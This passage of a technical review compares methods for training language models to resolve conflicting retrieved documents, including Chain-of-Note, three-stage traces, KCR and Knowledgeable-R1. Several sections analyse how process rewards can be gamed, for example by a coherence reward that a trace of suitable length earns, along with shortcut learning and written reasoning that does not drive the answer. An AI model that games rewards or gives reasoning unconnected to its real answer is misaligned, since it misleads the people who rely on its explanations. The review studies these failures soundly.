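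Another version learned to identify the wrong snippets before answering. It scored 38.2% on QACC's conflicting questions, 6.3 points lower than the version trained on answers alone. So training a model to write more about a conflict can also lower its score.

### Notes on every document

*Chain-of-Note* is an earlier method that has the model consider each document separately before answering. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, a closed model, to write notes on the search results for 10,000 questions. In these notes, GPT-4 classified each document as answering the question, giving useful background or being irrelevant. They then trained Llama 2-7B to write such notes, followed by an answer or "unknown". For comparison, they trained the same model on the same questions without the notes.

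On three question-answering datasets, the notes raised average exact match from 48.5% to 50.5%. When every document was irrelevant, the gain was much larger, from 39.7% to 47.7%. Irrelevant documents are easier to handle than conflicting ones because a model can discard each one without comparing it with anything else.

On questions about news from after the model's training, the notes raised the share of "unknown" answers from 6.1% to 15.0%. Exact match fell from 15.6% to 13.7%, so the model did not get better at finding the answers, though refusing more often may well be sensible for questions like these.

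### A trace in three stages

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained models on a more detailed trace, which has three stages:

1. **A verdict on each document.** The model says whether the document supports an answer, partly supports one or is irrelevant. It also notes the key fact and rates the source as high or low quality.
2. **A conflict type.** The model chooses one of five labels: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions or research outcomes, outdated information, or misinformation.
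3. **A response.** The model writes an answer with citations, or a fixed sentence saying that the evidence is insufficient.

If a user asks who runs a company, and one page names the current chief executive while another names the previous one, the model should mark both pages as relevant, label the conflict as outdated information, and give the current name. The model judges each page by whether its text bears on the question, not by whether it is right, and is instructed not to correct what the text says. It therefore chooses between two relevant pages late in the trace, when it writes a short reason for the conflict type and a plan of one or two sentences for the answer.

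The researchers used 943 examples for training and validation and a separate 736 for testing. The test set has about five documents per question. Of its questions, 608 are answerable from the documents, including 145 from QACC, and the other 128 call for a refusal. A panel of language models labelled the documents. People checked a sample of 100 verdicts, and their majority view matched the panel's in 92 cases.

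They fine-tuned four open models: Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. They used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the model's original weights at low precision. They tested each model before and after training with prompts of 1,965, 195 and 40 words, for a total of 12 before-and-after comparisons. The longest prompt describes the whole procedure. The shortest is an instruction to answer from the documents and to refuse only if necessary information is missing.

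Their scoring scheme, CATS (Conflict-Aware Trust Score), reports four scores between 0 and 1:

- **Refusal F1** combines the share of refusals that were right with the share of the 128 unanswerable questions that the model refused.
- **Behaviour adherence** measures whether the response handles the conflict as its type requires, for example by presenting both sides of a disagreement between experts.
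- **Factual grounding** is the share of claims that a document supports and the response cites.
- **Single-truth recall** measures how often the response gives the correct answer as its own conclusion. Quoting the answer without endorsing it doesn't count, and refusing scores 0.

Single-truth recall is the closest of the four to accuracy on the two-passage task, but the match is loose. It covers 487 questions, of which 140 involve outdated information and 37 involve misinformation. The other 310 have documents that agree or complement each other, so only about 36% of the score comes from questions where the model has to reject a competing answer.

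### Better refusals without a steady gain in right answers

No model scored above 0.429 in refusal F1 with any prompt before training, and every model scored at least 0.826 afterward. Single-truth recall rose in only 7 of the 12 comparisons. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 77% of the time (p = 0.77), so this is no evidence of a consistent gain.

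Each cell shows the score before and after training.

| Model | Refusal F1, 40 words | Recall, 1,965 words | Recall, 195 words | Recall, 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.015 → 0.934 | 0.634 → 0.727 | 0.720 → 0.705 | 0.710 → 0.714 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.000 → 0.839 | 0.563 → 0.644 | 0.590 → 0.613 | 0.700 → 0.627 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.031 → 0.881 | 0.561 → 0.687 | 0.648 → 0.693 | 0.757 → 0.686 |
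| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.015 → 0.911 | 0.733 → 0.749 | 0.780 → 0.758 | 0.773 → 0.738 |

Fine-tuning raised recall for all four models with the longest prompt but lowered it for three of them with the shortest, including a drop from 0.757 to 0.686 for Qwen2.5-7B. The trained models scored about the same with every prompt, while the untrained ones did worst with the longest. When each version uses its best prompt, the untrained version has higher recall for every model except Llama, where the trained version is slightly ahead.

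Refusals explain much of this pattern. With the longest prompt, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B refused 81 of the 128 unanswerable questions but also 169 of the 608 answerable ones. Only 32% of its refusals were right, and its refusal F1 was 0.429. After training, it correctly refused 123 questions and wrongly refused 19, which raised its F1 to 0.911. Each wrong refusal scores 0 in recall, so refusing fewer answerable questions raises recall even if the model is no better at choosing between conflicting answers.

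A rough calculation separates the two effects. If the wrong refusals were spread evenly over the answerable questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right on about 78% of the questions it tried to answer before training and about 71% after. The untrained model may have refused the hardest questions, which would make the 78% too high. But its recall was still 0.757 with the shortest prompt, when it refused hardly any answerable questions.

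Refusals don't explain all of the improvement, though. With the longest prompt, the untrained Mistral-7B wrongly refused only about 3% of the answerable questions, yet its recall still rose by 8 points after training. The untrained model may have had trouble following such a long prompt, since it scored 0.700 with the shortest one.

With the shortest prompt, wrong refusals became more common after training. They rose from about 2 to 49 for Mistral-7B and from 1 to 25 for Qwen2.5-32B, which could account for all of the recall these two models lost. For Qwen2.5-7B they rose from 1 to 18, which could account for at most half of its lost recall, so some of its answers must also have become worse.

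### Why knowing when to answer is a separate skill

A model can be good at deciding whether to answer but bad at choosing between conflicting answers, or vice versa. The first task requires judging whether the documents contain enough information, and the second requires judging which of two informative documents is right.

A test might have 80 questions on which two passages conflict and 20 on which no passage helps. A model that always answers and picks the right passage in 75% of the conflicts would give 60 right answers and have a refusal F1 of 0. A model that refuses exactly the 20 unanswerable questions and picks a passage at random on the rest would have a perfect refusal F1 of 1 but give only 40 right answers on average.

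A model can often recognise an unanswerable question by checking each document for an answer, without comparing the documents. In the test by Mishra and colleagues, the panel marked 39.3% of the documents for answerable questions as supporting an answer, compared with 3.6% of those for unanswerable ones. The same check would not help a model choose between the passages in the two-passage task, because both support an answer.

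The trained models may also have learned to refuse partly by recognising a question's source. All 128 unanswerable questions come from an existing dataset that also supplied refusal examples for training, and their documents keep that dataset's style of web address. The models probably didn't rely on this alone, because the answerable questions they wrongly refused had less supporting evidence. Only 12% to 20% of the documents for those questions supported an answer, compared with 41% to 43% for the answerable questions they answered.

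The gains in the other two scores are also weak evidence that the models became better at choosing between conflicting answers. With the shortest prompt, factual grounding rose from 0.03–0.11 to 0.79–0.86. But a claim counts as grounded only if the response cites a document, and the shortest prompt has no instruction to cite, so the models rarely did so before fine-tuning. With the two longer prompts, there was clear evidence of better grounding in only two of eight comparisons. Behaviour adherence rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but the gains were small and this score is the hardest to judge.

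### Training on the answers alone

The gain in refusals could come from fine-tuning on hundreds of example questions, even without traces. To test this, Mishra and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 862 examples, with only the final answer or refusal as the target. This *answer-only* control separates the effect of the traces from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

Answer-only training produced most of the improvement in refusal F1. With the shortest prompt, it raised Llama's score from 0.015 to 0.796, while training on traces raised it to 0.934. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 0.031, 0.743 and 0.881. Adding the trace mainly reduced wrong refusals. Answer-only models were right in 67% to 70% of their refusals, compared with 86% to 88% for models trained on traces.

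Single-truth recall was also higher with the trace, by 1.7 points for Llama and 7.3 for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama's gain is about eight questions and could easily be chance. Qwen's is probably real, but its recall still fell from 0.757 before any training to 0.686 after training on traces, compared with 0.613 after training on answers.

Wrong refusals affect this comparison too, since the answer-only models refused almost 9% of the answerable questions and the models trained on traces refused about 3%. If these refusals were again spread evenly, Qwen2.5-7B was right on about 67% of the questions it answered after answer-only training and 71% after training on traces. Llama did better after answer-only training, with 76% right, than after training on traces, with 73%. On this estimate, training on traces had no consistent effect on which answer the models chose.

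The control was also not quite equal, because the models trained on traces had more training data as well as more information about each example. They saw 27 or 48 additional examples, and their training sets had 12,659 or 13,349 entries instead of 10,344. For some of the additional entries, the model had to give only the document verdicts or only the conflict type.

### Asking for the reasoning without training

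Mishra and colleagues also compared their method with two prompts for the untrained models. One asked for notes in the style of Chain-of-Note, and the other gave solved examples with chain-of-thought reasoning. With the Chain-of-Note prompt, the models made no correct refusals. With the chain-of-thought prompt, they correctly refused between 32 and 85 of the 128 unanswerable questions, with refusal F1 between 0.302 and 0.525.

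The trained models had no such lead on single-truth recall. The table also includes the scores from the shortest prompt, which asks for no notes or reasoning.

| Version | Llama 3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 40-word prompt | 0.710 | 0.700 | 0.757 |
| Untrained, Chain-of-Note prompt | 0.658 | 0.676 | 0.719 |
| Untrained, chain-of-thought with examples | 0.678 | 0.528 | 0.724 |
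| Trained on answers, 40-word prompt | 0.696 | not scored | 0.613 |
| Trained on traces, 40-word prompt | 0.714 | 0.627 | 0.686 |

For all three models, the 40-word prompt gave higher recall than either request for written reasoning. Some of the gaps are small enough to be chance, but none suggests that writing more helps. Refusals partly explain Mistral-7B's low score with chain-of-thought, since its published scores imply that it refused about 110 answerable questions. The 40-word length was only a request, though, and Qwen2.5-7B's replies to that prompt averaged 377 characters, which leaves room for a sentence or two of explanation.

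### Supplying the correct labels

If a model chooses wrongly because it misjudged the documents or the type of conflict, giving it the correct labels should help. Mishra and colleagues gave the trained models the correct conflict type, the correct verdicts and key facts, or both in the prompt.

Giving models the correct conflict type raised behaviour adherence by 0.013 on average and had no clear effect on anything else. Average single-truth recall fell by 0.005. Telling a model that a conflict is due to outdated information evidently didn't help it find the current answer.

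The correct verdicts and key facts had a larger effect. They raised factual grounding by 0.047, improving it in all 12 comparisons, and single-truth recall by 0.026, improving it in 9 of the 12 (p = 0.15). Even with correct notes on every document, the models gave only slightly more right answers. Most of their remaining errors must arise when they turn the notes into an answer, or come from information missing from the notes, such as which of two relevant documents is true.

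Mishra and colleagues take these results as evidence that the stages are separable, because each label mainly affected the scores it should. That makes the trace useful for finding where a system fails. The untrained models, which had never learned to use such labels, got worse on most scores when they received them, and the conflict type alone lowered their factual grounding by 0.238.

### The cost, and how far to trust the scores

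Training on traces makes responses about ten times as long as training on answers alone. With the shortest prompt, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 2,495 characters on average after training on traces and 254 after training on answers. For Llama 3.1-8B, the averages were 2,425 and 241. Training on traces also led to fewer wrong refusals, which may justify the longer responses in a system where refusing an answerable question is a serious problem.

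A fixed rule determines whether a response is a refusal, so refusal F1 needs no judge. For the other scores, a panel of three open language models judged the responses by weighted vote. Four people checked the panel's judgments in 650 reviews of 350 responses. The table shows how often they agreed, along with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Score | Agreement between people and the panel | Kappa |
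|---|---|---|
| Factual grounding | 89.9% | 0.78 |
| Single-truth recall | 90.8% | 0.79 |
| Behaviour adherence | 74.5% | 0.41 |

Agreement on single-truth recall is good, although the 9% disagreement rate is larger than most of the changes in recall. The study reports agreement by model and conflict type but not by whether the model had been trained, so the panel may have made different mistakes before and after training. The results for behaviour adherence are much less certain, especially for misinformation, where kappa was only 0.15.

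### Labels or written reasoning?

Unlike answer-only training, training on traces gives the model additional labels (the verdicts and conflict types) and teaches it to write a trace before it answers. Either difference could explain the better refusals. Training a model on the same labels without the written trace, for example as separate short exercises, and then having it answer directly would separate the two effects. Mishra and colleagues plan such a control but have not run it.

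If that model refused as accurately as one that writes the trace, the labels would explain the benefit, and users could get it without responses ten times as long. If it did worse, writing the trace would itself help. The existing results fit both explanations.

Yu and colleagues ran a similar test with Chain-of-Note. They trained Llama 2-7B to write notes before answering half of the time and to answer directly the other half, then tested it with direct answers only. It handled irrelevant documents slightly less well than the model that wrote notes, but consistently better than the one trained without notes. It took 0.61 seconds per question instead of 12.02. The model therefore kept much of the benefit without writing notes, as Phi-3-Medium did when it explained its answers afterwards. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, build on the same idea for conflicts with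 memory by training a model on debates between models and then having it answer directly.

Even if writing a trace helps, the reason may not be its content. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained small models on deliberately incorrect traces. Most of their testing used questions about what else was true of a person at a given time, such as where someone worked while also employed at a certain university. A correct trace includes the relation between the two periods and a quotation of the fact that answers the question. An incorrect trace gets both wrong but still ends with the right answer.

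Qwen3-1.7B scored 60.3% after training on answers alone, 52.9% with correct traces and 63.9% with incorrect ones. Llama 3.1-8B scored 82.9%, 82.0% and 79.3% respectively. On a set of real search queries, Qwen3-1.7B scored 3.4% with answers alone, 26.3% with correct traces and 20.3% with incorrect ones, so incorrect traces produced about three quarters of the gain that correct ones did. These questions don't involve conflicting documents, and the results vary a lot between datasets. But the same test would be easy to run on the three-stage trace, by training a model on shuffled verdicts and conflict types with the correct final answers.

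## Reinforcement learning on pairs of conflicting answers

Fine-tuning on explanations trains a model to imitate finished reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes similar attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning has raised the accuracy of small open models on the two-passage task from about 50% to almost 90%. The gain is far too large to be due to chance, but much of it may come from quirks of the test pairs rather than careful comparison.

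### A method built for the two-passage task

In *Disentangling Reasoning Logic to Resolve Explicit Knowledge Conflicts*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small open models with a method called KCR (Knowledge Conflict Reasoning). The prompt contains a question, two candidate answers and a statement that only one is correct. The model must write out its thinking and then give a single answer. The pairs come from the PopQA and StrategyQA data of Xie and colleagues, in which language models wrote supporting text for both answers. Zheng and colleagues used 7,198 questions from PopQA and 1,244 from StrategyQA, with 80% for training and 10% for testing.

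They chose reinforcement learning because they expected fine-tuning to teach a model particular conflicts instead of a general way to resolve them. There is also no single correct chain of steps to imitate, since people can settle the same conflict in several valid ways. They also worried that models blend facts from both passages, so they wanted a reward that discourages this.

KCR first turns each passage into a set of short chains:

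1. Identify the main entity and relation in the question, such as "Trombone Concerto" and "composer".
2. For the text version, have a language model list chains from the passage that connect entities through relations.
3. For the graph version, have GPT-4o-mini turn the passage into a small knowledge graph, then collect the paths that involve the main entity or relation.

For a question about who composed the Trombone Concerto, one chain links Rimsky-Korsakov to the concerto through "composed" and 1877. The model reads the original passages, and the chains are used only to score what it writes.

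### The three rewards

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, while a *process reward* scores the steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the field, explains that process rewards give more detailed feedback but are easier to exploit if they measure the wrong thing. KCR combines an outcome reward with two rewards for the reasoning trace.

The *coherence reward* compares how much the text changes from one step to the next. An embedding model converts each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and KCR rescales the list into a probability distribution D. The coherence score of a trace R is the sum of the differences between neighbouring steps:

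l(R) = JS(D₁, D₂) + JS(D₂, D₃) + … + JS(Dₙ₋₁, Dₙ)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Let R₀ be the model's own trace, R₁ the chains from the correct answer's passage, and R₂ the chains from the other passage. The model earns 1 point if

|l(R₀) − l(R₁)| < |l(R₀) − l(R₂)|

and 0 otherwise. Zheng and colleagues want the model to follow the logical structure of the true passage, but this rule compares only two sums and never checks whether the steps have similar content. Because each extra step adds to the sum, a trace can earn the reward by having a suitable length.

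In the trombone example, the true passage produced eight chains and the false one six. If every jump between steps were 0.1, the sums would be 0.7 and 0.5, and any trace with a sum above 0.6 would earn the reward. Eight sentences about the weather would earn it too if the jumps between them were as large. The trained model's trace has six steps, so at that jump size it would earn nothing, although its answer is correct. Real jumps vary in size, so the reward doesn't depend on length alone, and a model that restates the true passage point by point would also often earn it.

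The *consistency reward* checks whether the trace and the answer support the same side. KCR measures the similarity of two texts by how many edits would turn one into the other. The model earns 1 point if its trace is more similar to the chains for the answer it chose than to the chains for the other answer. The reward does not depend on which answer is correct, so a wrong answer with matching reasoning also earns the point. Zheng and colleagues designed it this way to stop the model from learning correct answers while neglecting flawed reasoning. But a good comparison discusses both passages, so small differences in wording could decide which set of chains the trace resembles more.

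The *correctness reward* is for the right final answer. The total is

r = R_coherence + R_consistency + R_correctness.

### How GRPO uses the rewards

The training algorithm is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of outputs, and each output's reward is compared with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

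Training then raises the probability of words in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of words in outputs with a negative one. A limit on each update keeps the model from changing too much at once.

In this invented group of four outputs, the last column shows the advantages in plain GRPO, which rewards only correctness.

| Output | Coherence | Consistency | Correctness | Total | Advantage in KCR | Advantage in plain GRPO |
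|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, matching trace | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1.41 | +1 |
| Right answer, trace closer to the false passage | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| Wrong answer, matching trace of a suitable length | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong answer, matching trace of an unsuitable length | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.41 | −1 |

The mean total is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. KCR treats the second and third outputs alike, although only one of them is right, while plain GRPO encourages the second and discourages the third. If all four outputs had the same total, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group.

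### Accuracy before and after training

These are the accuracies in percent, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. The models wrote out their thinking both before and after training.

| Model | PopQA, before | PopQA, text chains | PopQA, graph chains | StrategyQA, before | StrategyQA, text chains | StrategyQA, graph chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 49.6 | 84.2 | 87.5 | 51.2 | 77.6 | 82.4 |
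| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.5 | 86.7 | 80.1 | 59.2 | 83.2 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 54.3 | 74.7 | 90.3 | 53.6 | 58.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 54.3 | 68.6 | 69.6 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 56.0 |

The PopQA test set has about 720 questions, so the standard error is 1.9 percentage points for a score near 50% and 1.3 for Qwen2.5-7B's 86.7%. That model answered 275 more questions correctly after training. Even if every answer had switched from right to wrong or wrong to right, McNemar's statistic would be 105, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Exact match also rose, from 41.8% to 82.5%, so a lenient judge can't explain the gain.

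The StrategyQA test set has only about 124 questions, but Qwen2.5-7B's gain of 24 points is still significant, with standard errors of 4.4 points before training and 3.3 after. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B gained ten correct answers with text chains and none with graph chains, which could be chance. With thinking off, its two scores after training are doubtful. They correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 720 but not out of 124 or 125, so they may come from a different test set.

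Zheng and colleagues describe their scores as averages over three runs. But each PopQA score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 720, and an average of three different runs would match one only about a third of the time. The scores may therefore come from single runs, which would leave the variation between training runs unknown. That variation may be large, since graph chains beat text chains by 15.6 points for Qwen3-8B with thinking off but lost by 6.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

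*KCR* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported much smaller gains from the same starting scores. On PopQA, Llama 3.2-3B reached 60.7%, compared with 87.5% in the final version, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.2%, compared with 86.7%. On StrategyQA, the two models answered only five and four more questions correctly, respectively. The earlier version trained the models with LoRA, which the final version doesn't mention, so the size of the gain may depend heavily on how the models are trained.

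The comparisons with other methods are less reliable than the gains. Three decoding methods, which adjust the probabilities of a model's next words, have identical scores on all six measures. A fourth, CAD, has identical scores for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Different methods and models would very rarely get exactly the same scores, so some rows are probably copies.

The earlier version also reported that a trained 7B model beat the untrained Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 42.9% on PopQA. However, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B also beat the 32B model, scoring 48.5%. Zheng and colleagues found that the larger Qwen models often switched to other languages, which lowered their scores on an English test. Only 63.2% of Qwen2.5-14B's replies were entirely in English, compared with 98.3% for the 7B model.

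### What the gain measures

The gain from training does not measure how much chain-of-thought helps, because Zheng and colleagues included no baseline in which a model was asked or forced to answer directly after reading both passages. Untrained small models that wrote out a comparison scored 48.5% to 54.3% on PopQA, about the same as a coin toss.

On StrategyQA, some models did better without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.8% from memory alone and 59.2% with the two passages. Training raised its score with the passages to 83.2%, but 9.6 points of that 24-point gain only recovered the accuracy it had lost when given them. Qwen3-8B with thinking on fell from 76.0% to 56.0% when it received the passages, and reached at most 64.0% after training.

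Qwen3-8B also learned less on PopQA with thinking mode on. Before training, the model scored 54.3% with it on or off. After training with graph chains, it scored 69.6% with thinking on and 90.3% with it off. The model is prompted to write out its reasoning in both cases, so turning the mode off doesn't remove the trace. The smaller gain with thinking on is odd if training worked by improving the model's reasoning, because the mode is meant for longer reasoning. One possible cause is the coherence reward, since a very long trace may have a far larger sum than either set of chains. Such a trace would then earn the reward whenever the true passage had the larger sum, whatever the trace contained.

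### A structured prompt on the same task

Zheng and colleagues also tested Astute RAG, one of the baselines in the MADAM-RAG experiments. This method asks an untrained model to organise the evidence before it answers:

1. Write down what it remembers about the question, or say that it doesn't know.
2. Group the remembered text and the passages that agree, keep conflicting information apart, and drop anything irrelevant.
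3. Reason over the groups and answer.

The method lowered the scores of all three small models on PopQA: Llama 3.2-3B from 49.6% to 39.7%, Qwen2.5-7B from 48.5% to 43.8%, and Qwen3-8B from 54.3% to 50.3%. On StrategyQA, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 59.2% to 36.8%. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the method's heavy demands on reasoning.

The models also often failed to choose. On PopQA, 74.6% of Llama's replies contained the right answer somewhere, but the judge accepted only 39.7%. With the closed model GPT-5.1, Astute RAG scored 66.9% on PopQA, still about 20 points below the trained 3B model.

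### Whether the models learned a shortcut

A score of 87.5% on these pairs is surprising for a 3-billion-parameter model. Without passages, Llama 3.2-3B answered only 17.6% of the PopQA questions correctly. If it answered those from memory and guessed on the rest, it would score 17.6 + 82.4 / 2, or about 59%. GPT-5.1 answered 49.4% correctly without passages, and the same calculation gives it about 75%. These estimates are rough because recognising a right answer is easier than recalling it, but a 3B model is unlikely to recognise enough obscure facts to reach 87.5%.

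The trained models must therefore have used something in the pairs themselves. They may have become better at spotting details that don't fit together, but ChatGPT's passages are mostly coherent, so there may be few such details to find. The other possibility is that they learned a *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with the correct answer in this dataset but wouldn't in documents from elsewhere.

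Writing style is one possible cue. In the trombone example, the false passage is mostly general praise and ends by announcing that "we can confidently confirm" its answer. The second half of the true passage reads like an encyclopedia entry, with three named movements and a premiere at Kronstadt on 16 March 1878. If many pairs differ in this way, which one example can't establish, a model can learn to choose the passage that sounds like an encyclopedia.

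Another candidate is whether a passage supports the answer that some model gave from memory or an opposing answer. Each pair has one passage of each kind. Since exactly one answer in each KCR pair is correct, the opposing answer must be right whenever the remembered one is wrong. Llama2-7B answered only 24.1% of PopQA questions correctly from memory, so in pairs built from its answers, always choosing the opposing passage would be right about three quarters of the time.

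The order of the answers could reveal the same thing. Zheng and colleagues do not say that they randomised it, and in their example the correct answer comes second. If remembered answers usually came first, a model could learn to favour the second answer without reading either passage. It could also learn which answers are often right, such as "politician" for questions about someone's occupation.

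The strongest evidence against a simple shortcut comes from comparing KCR with other kinds of training. Zheng and colleagues found that KCR clearly outperformed both supervised fine-tuning and plain GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA, and that the coherence reward contributed most. Both baselines would also have rewarded a shortcut. However, the coherence reward uses the correct-answer label, so it gives the model a second signal about which passage is right. That signal could help the model learn a shortcut faster, just as it could help it learn better reasoning faster.

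Zheng and colleagues tested their models on pairs made the same way as the training pairs, and they acknowledge evaluating the method only in controlled settings. Several simple tests could distinguish between the two explanations. A researcher could reverse the order of the answers, remove the question to see whether the model still finds the true passage, or test the model on conflicting web pages, where knowing ChatGPT's style would help little.

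### A correct answer with a faulty reason

The traces are only weak evidence of better reasoning. In the trombone example, before training, Qwen2.5-7B generated the claim that Rimsky-Korsakov was not known for a trombone concerto, and chose Johann Georg Albrechtsberger because his passage was detailed. After training, it compared the two composers in six numbered steps and chose Rimsky-Korsakov, the reference answer.

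The new trace looks much more careful. It notes that the two men lived at different times and that 1877, the date in the second passage, falls within Rimsky-Korsakov's lifetime. It then claims that the first passage gives no information about when the concerto was composed. In fact, that passage dates it to the late 1700s, which fits Albrechtsberger's lifetime equally well. Without this error, the comparison of dates gives no reason to prefer either composer. (Both men really did write a trombone concerto, so the question has two good answers.)

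Zheng and colleagues interpret such traces as more methodical reasoning. But the model could have chosen the second passage for some other reason and then written six plausible steps. The researchers didn't remove or change the trace to see whether the answer depended on it, or train a version that answers directly.

### Training a model to resist a misleading passage

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, used GRPO mainly for conflicts between retrieved passages and the model's memory. They were concerned that models learn to trust passages too much because passages are usually helpful in training. When a passage is wrong, a model training with ordinary GRPO rarely samples an answer from memory that could be rewarded.

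The Knowledgeable-R1 method has the model write some answers with the passages in the prompt and others from memory, without them. It then calculates how likely the model would be to give each remembered answer if the passages were present. If the remembered answer is right, training raises that probability. When a remembered answer does worse than the group, another rule reduces its penalty, to as little as 1% of the normal size, so that the model doesn't stop using its memory too early.

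The training data contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect passages from ConFiQA, a dataset of questions with altered facts. The table shows exact match in percent. The first two columns for each model cover multi-step questions with a correct or an incorrect passage, and the third covers questions where the prompt contains evidence for both sides.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, correct | Qwen2.5-7B, wrong | Qwen2.5-7B, both | Llama 3.1-8B, correct | Llama 3.1-8B, wrong | Llama 3.1-8B, both |
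|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65.7 | 13.5 | 59.5 | 64.9 | 22.9 | 61.2 |
| Astute RAG, untrained | 65.5 | 12.8 | 54.2 | 65.8 | 17.0 | 59.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.0 | 24.9 | 68.5 | 72.9 | 42.6 | 70.1 |
| Plain GRPO | 77.6 | 26.9 | 75.3 | 78.1 | 41.6 | 76.6 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 75.1 | 43.9 | 76.3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 73.7 |

Knowledgeable-R1 made both models much better at answering correctly when given a wrong passage. Compared with plain GRPO, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 17.0 points when the passage was wrong and lowered it by 2.5 points when the passage was correct. On an even mix of the two, accuracy was 59.5%, up from 52.3% with plain GRPO, so the training did more than make the model favour its memory over the passage.

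Part of the help may have come from leftover details in the wrong passages that still fit the true answer. After training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 36.7% of these questions correctly from memory alone and 43.9% with a wrong passage in the prompt.

The resistance also depended on the share of training passages that were wrong. When half were wrong, Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.9% on questions with wrong passages. When 1% were wrong, it scored 17.3%, compared with 14.3% for plain GRPO. Lin and colleagues take that 3-point advantage as evidence that the model learned when to distrust a passage and not just how often passages are wrong. Better evidence for their view is that the model's accuracy with correct passages rose from 72.1% to 75.1% as the share of wrong passages in training grew from 1% to 50%, so seeing more wrong passages didn't make it reject correct ones.

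The results are weaker for conflicts between passages. Knowledgeable-R1 beat plain GRPO by 1.0 point for Qwen2.5-7B, but trailed it by 2.9 points for Llama 3.1-8B and 1.5 points for Qwen2.5-14B. (The paper's text describes it as the best method for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama, but plain GRPO scored higher for Llama in the table.) Encouraging a model to use its memory has limited value here, since Qwen2.5-7B could answer only 29.7% of these questions without passages.

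Plain GRPO, which rewards only the right answer, raised both models' scores by more than 15 points on this task. KCR's gains were more than twice as large, but they were measured on different pairs, so the difference doesn't show that its extra rewards work better.

Comparing the fine-tuned models with the GRPO-trained models gives a rough estimate of how much of the improvement requires written reasoning. The fine-tuned models were prompted to answer directly, while the GRPO-trained models reasoned first. Fine-tuning still achieved 9.0 of the 15.8 points that Qwen2.5-7B gained from GRPO, and 9.0 of Llama's 15.4, so more than half of the improvement was possible without written reasoning. The rest could come from the reasoning or from the different training method, and separating the two would require training with GRPO on direct answers.

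### Reinforcement learning with and without reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, compared a version of Qwen2.5-3B that reasoned before answering with one that had to answer at once. They used 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation, and trained both versions with GRPO on 20,000 examples of each, rewarding only the answer.

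They also measured two properties of the written reasoning. *Causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) tests whether the answer depends on the trace. The researchers cut the trace after each of its T tokens and find the probability p_k that the model would give its final answer after reading only the first k tokens. They compare this with p_T, the probability after the full trace:

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

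CIR is 0 if the model gives its answer a probability of 90% from the first word to the last, and high if the answer becomes likely only near the end.

*Sufficiency of reasoning* (SR) tests whether someone else could follow the trace. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise.

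Training usually raised accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, which means the model had practically settled on its answer before it began to reason. In an extreme case, Llama 3.2-3B's reasoning on a number puzzle shrank to "reasoning process here", the placeholder from the prompt.

The direct-answer models show that such reasoning often wasn't needed. On tasks where both CIR and SR ended below 0.15, average accuracy was about 5 points lower after training with reasoning than after training with direct answers. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, training with reasoning was 18 points better.

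Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Where accuracy improved less, SR fell on 63% of tasks. KCR's gains on PopQA were also smaller, at 14 to 38 points, although results from puzzles may not carry over to conflicting passages. On difficult competition mathematics, where a model can hardly skip the intermediate steps, accuracy rose from 11% to 56% and CIR from 0.23 to 0.51. Choosing between two passages could resemble either the puzzles or the mathematics. A model doesn't need a trace to find a passage with a recognisable style, but it may well need one if the answer depends on combining facts from both passages.

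Yu and colleagues found two ways to make the reasoning matter more. The first was to fine-tune the model on a few reasoning traces from o3-mini before reinforcement learning. They tried this on eight tasks where both measures had been close to 0. They left the final answers out of the traces so that the model would learn only how to reason. With 64 traces, CIR ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Final accuracy also rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of traces.

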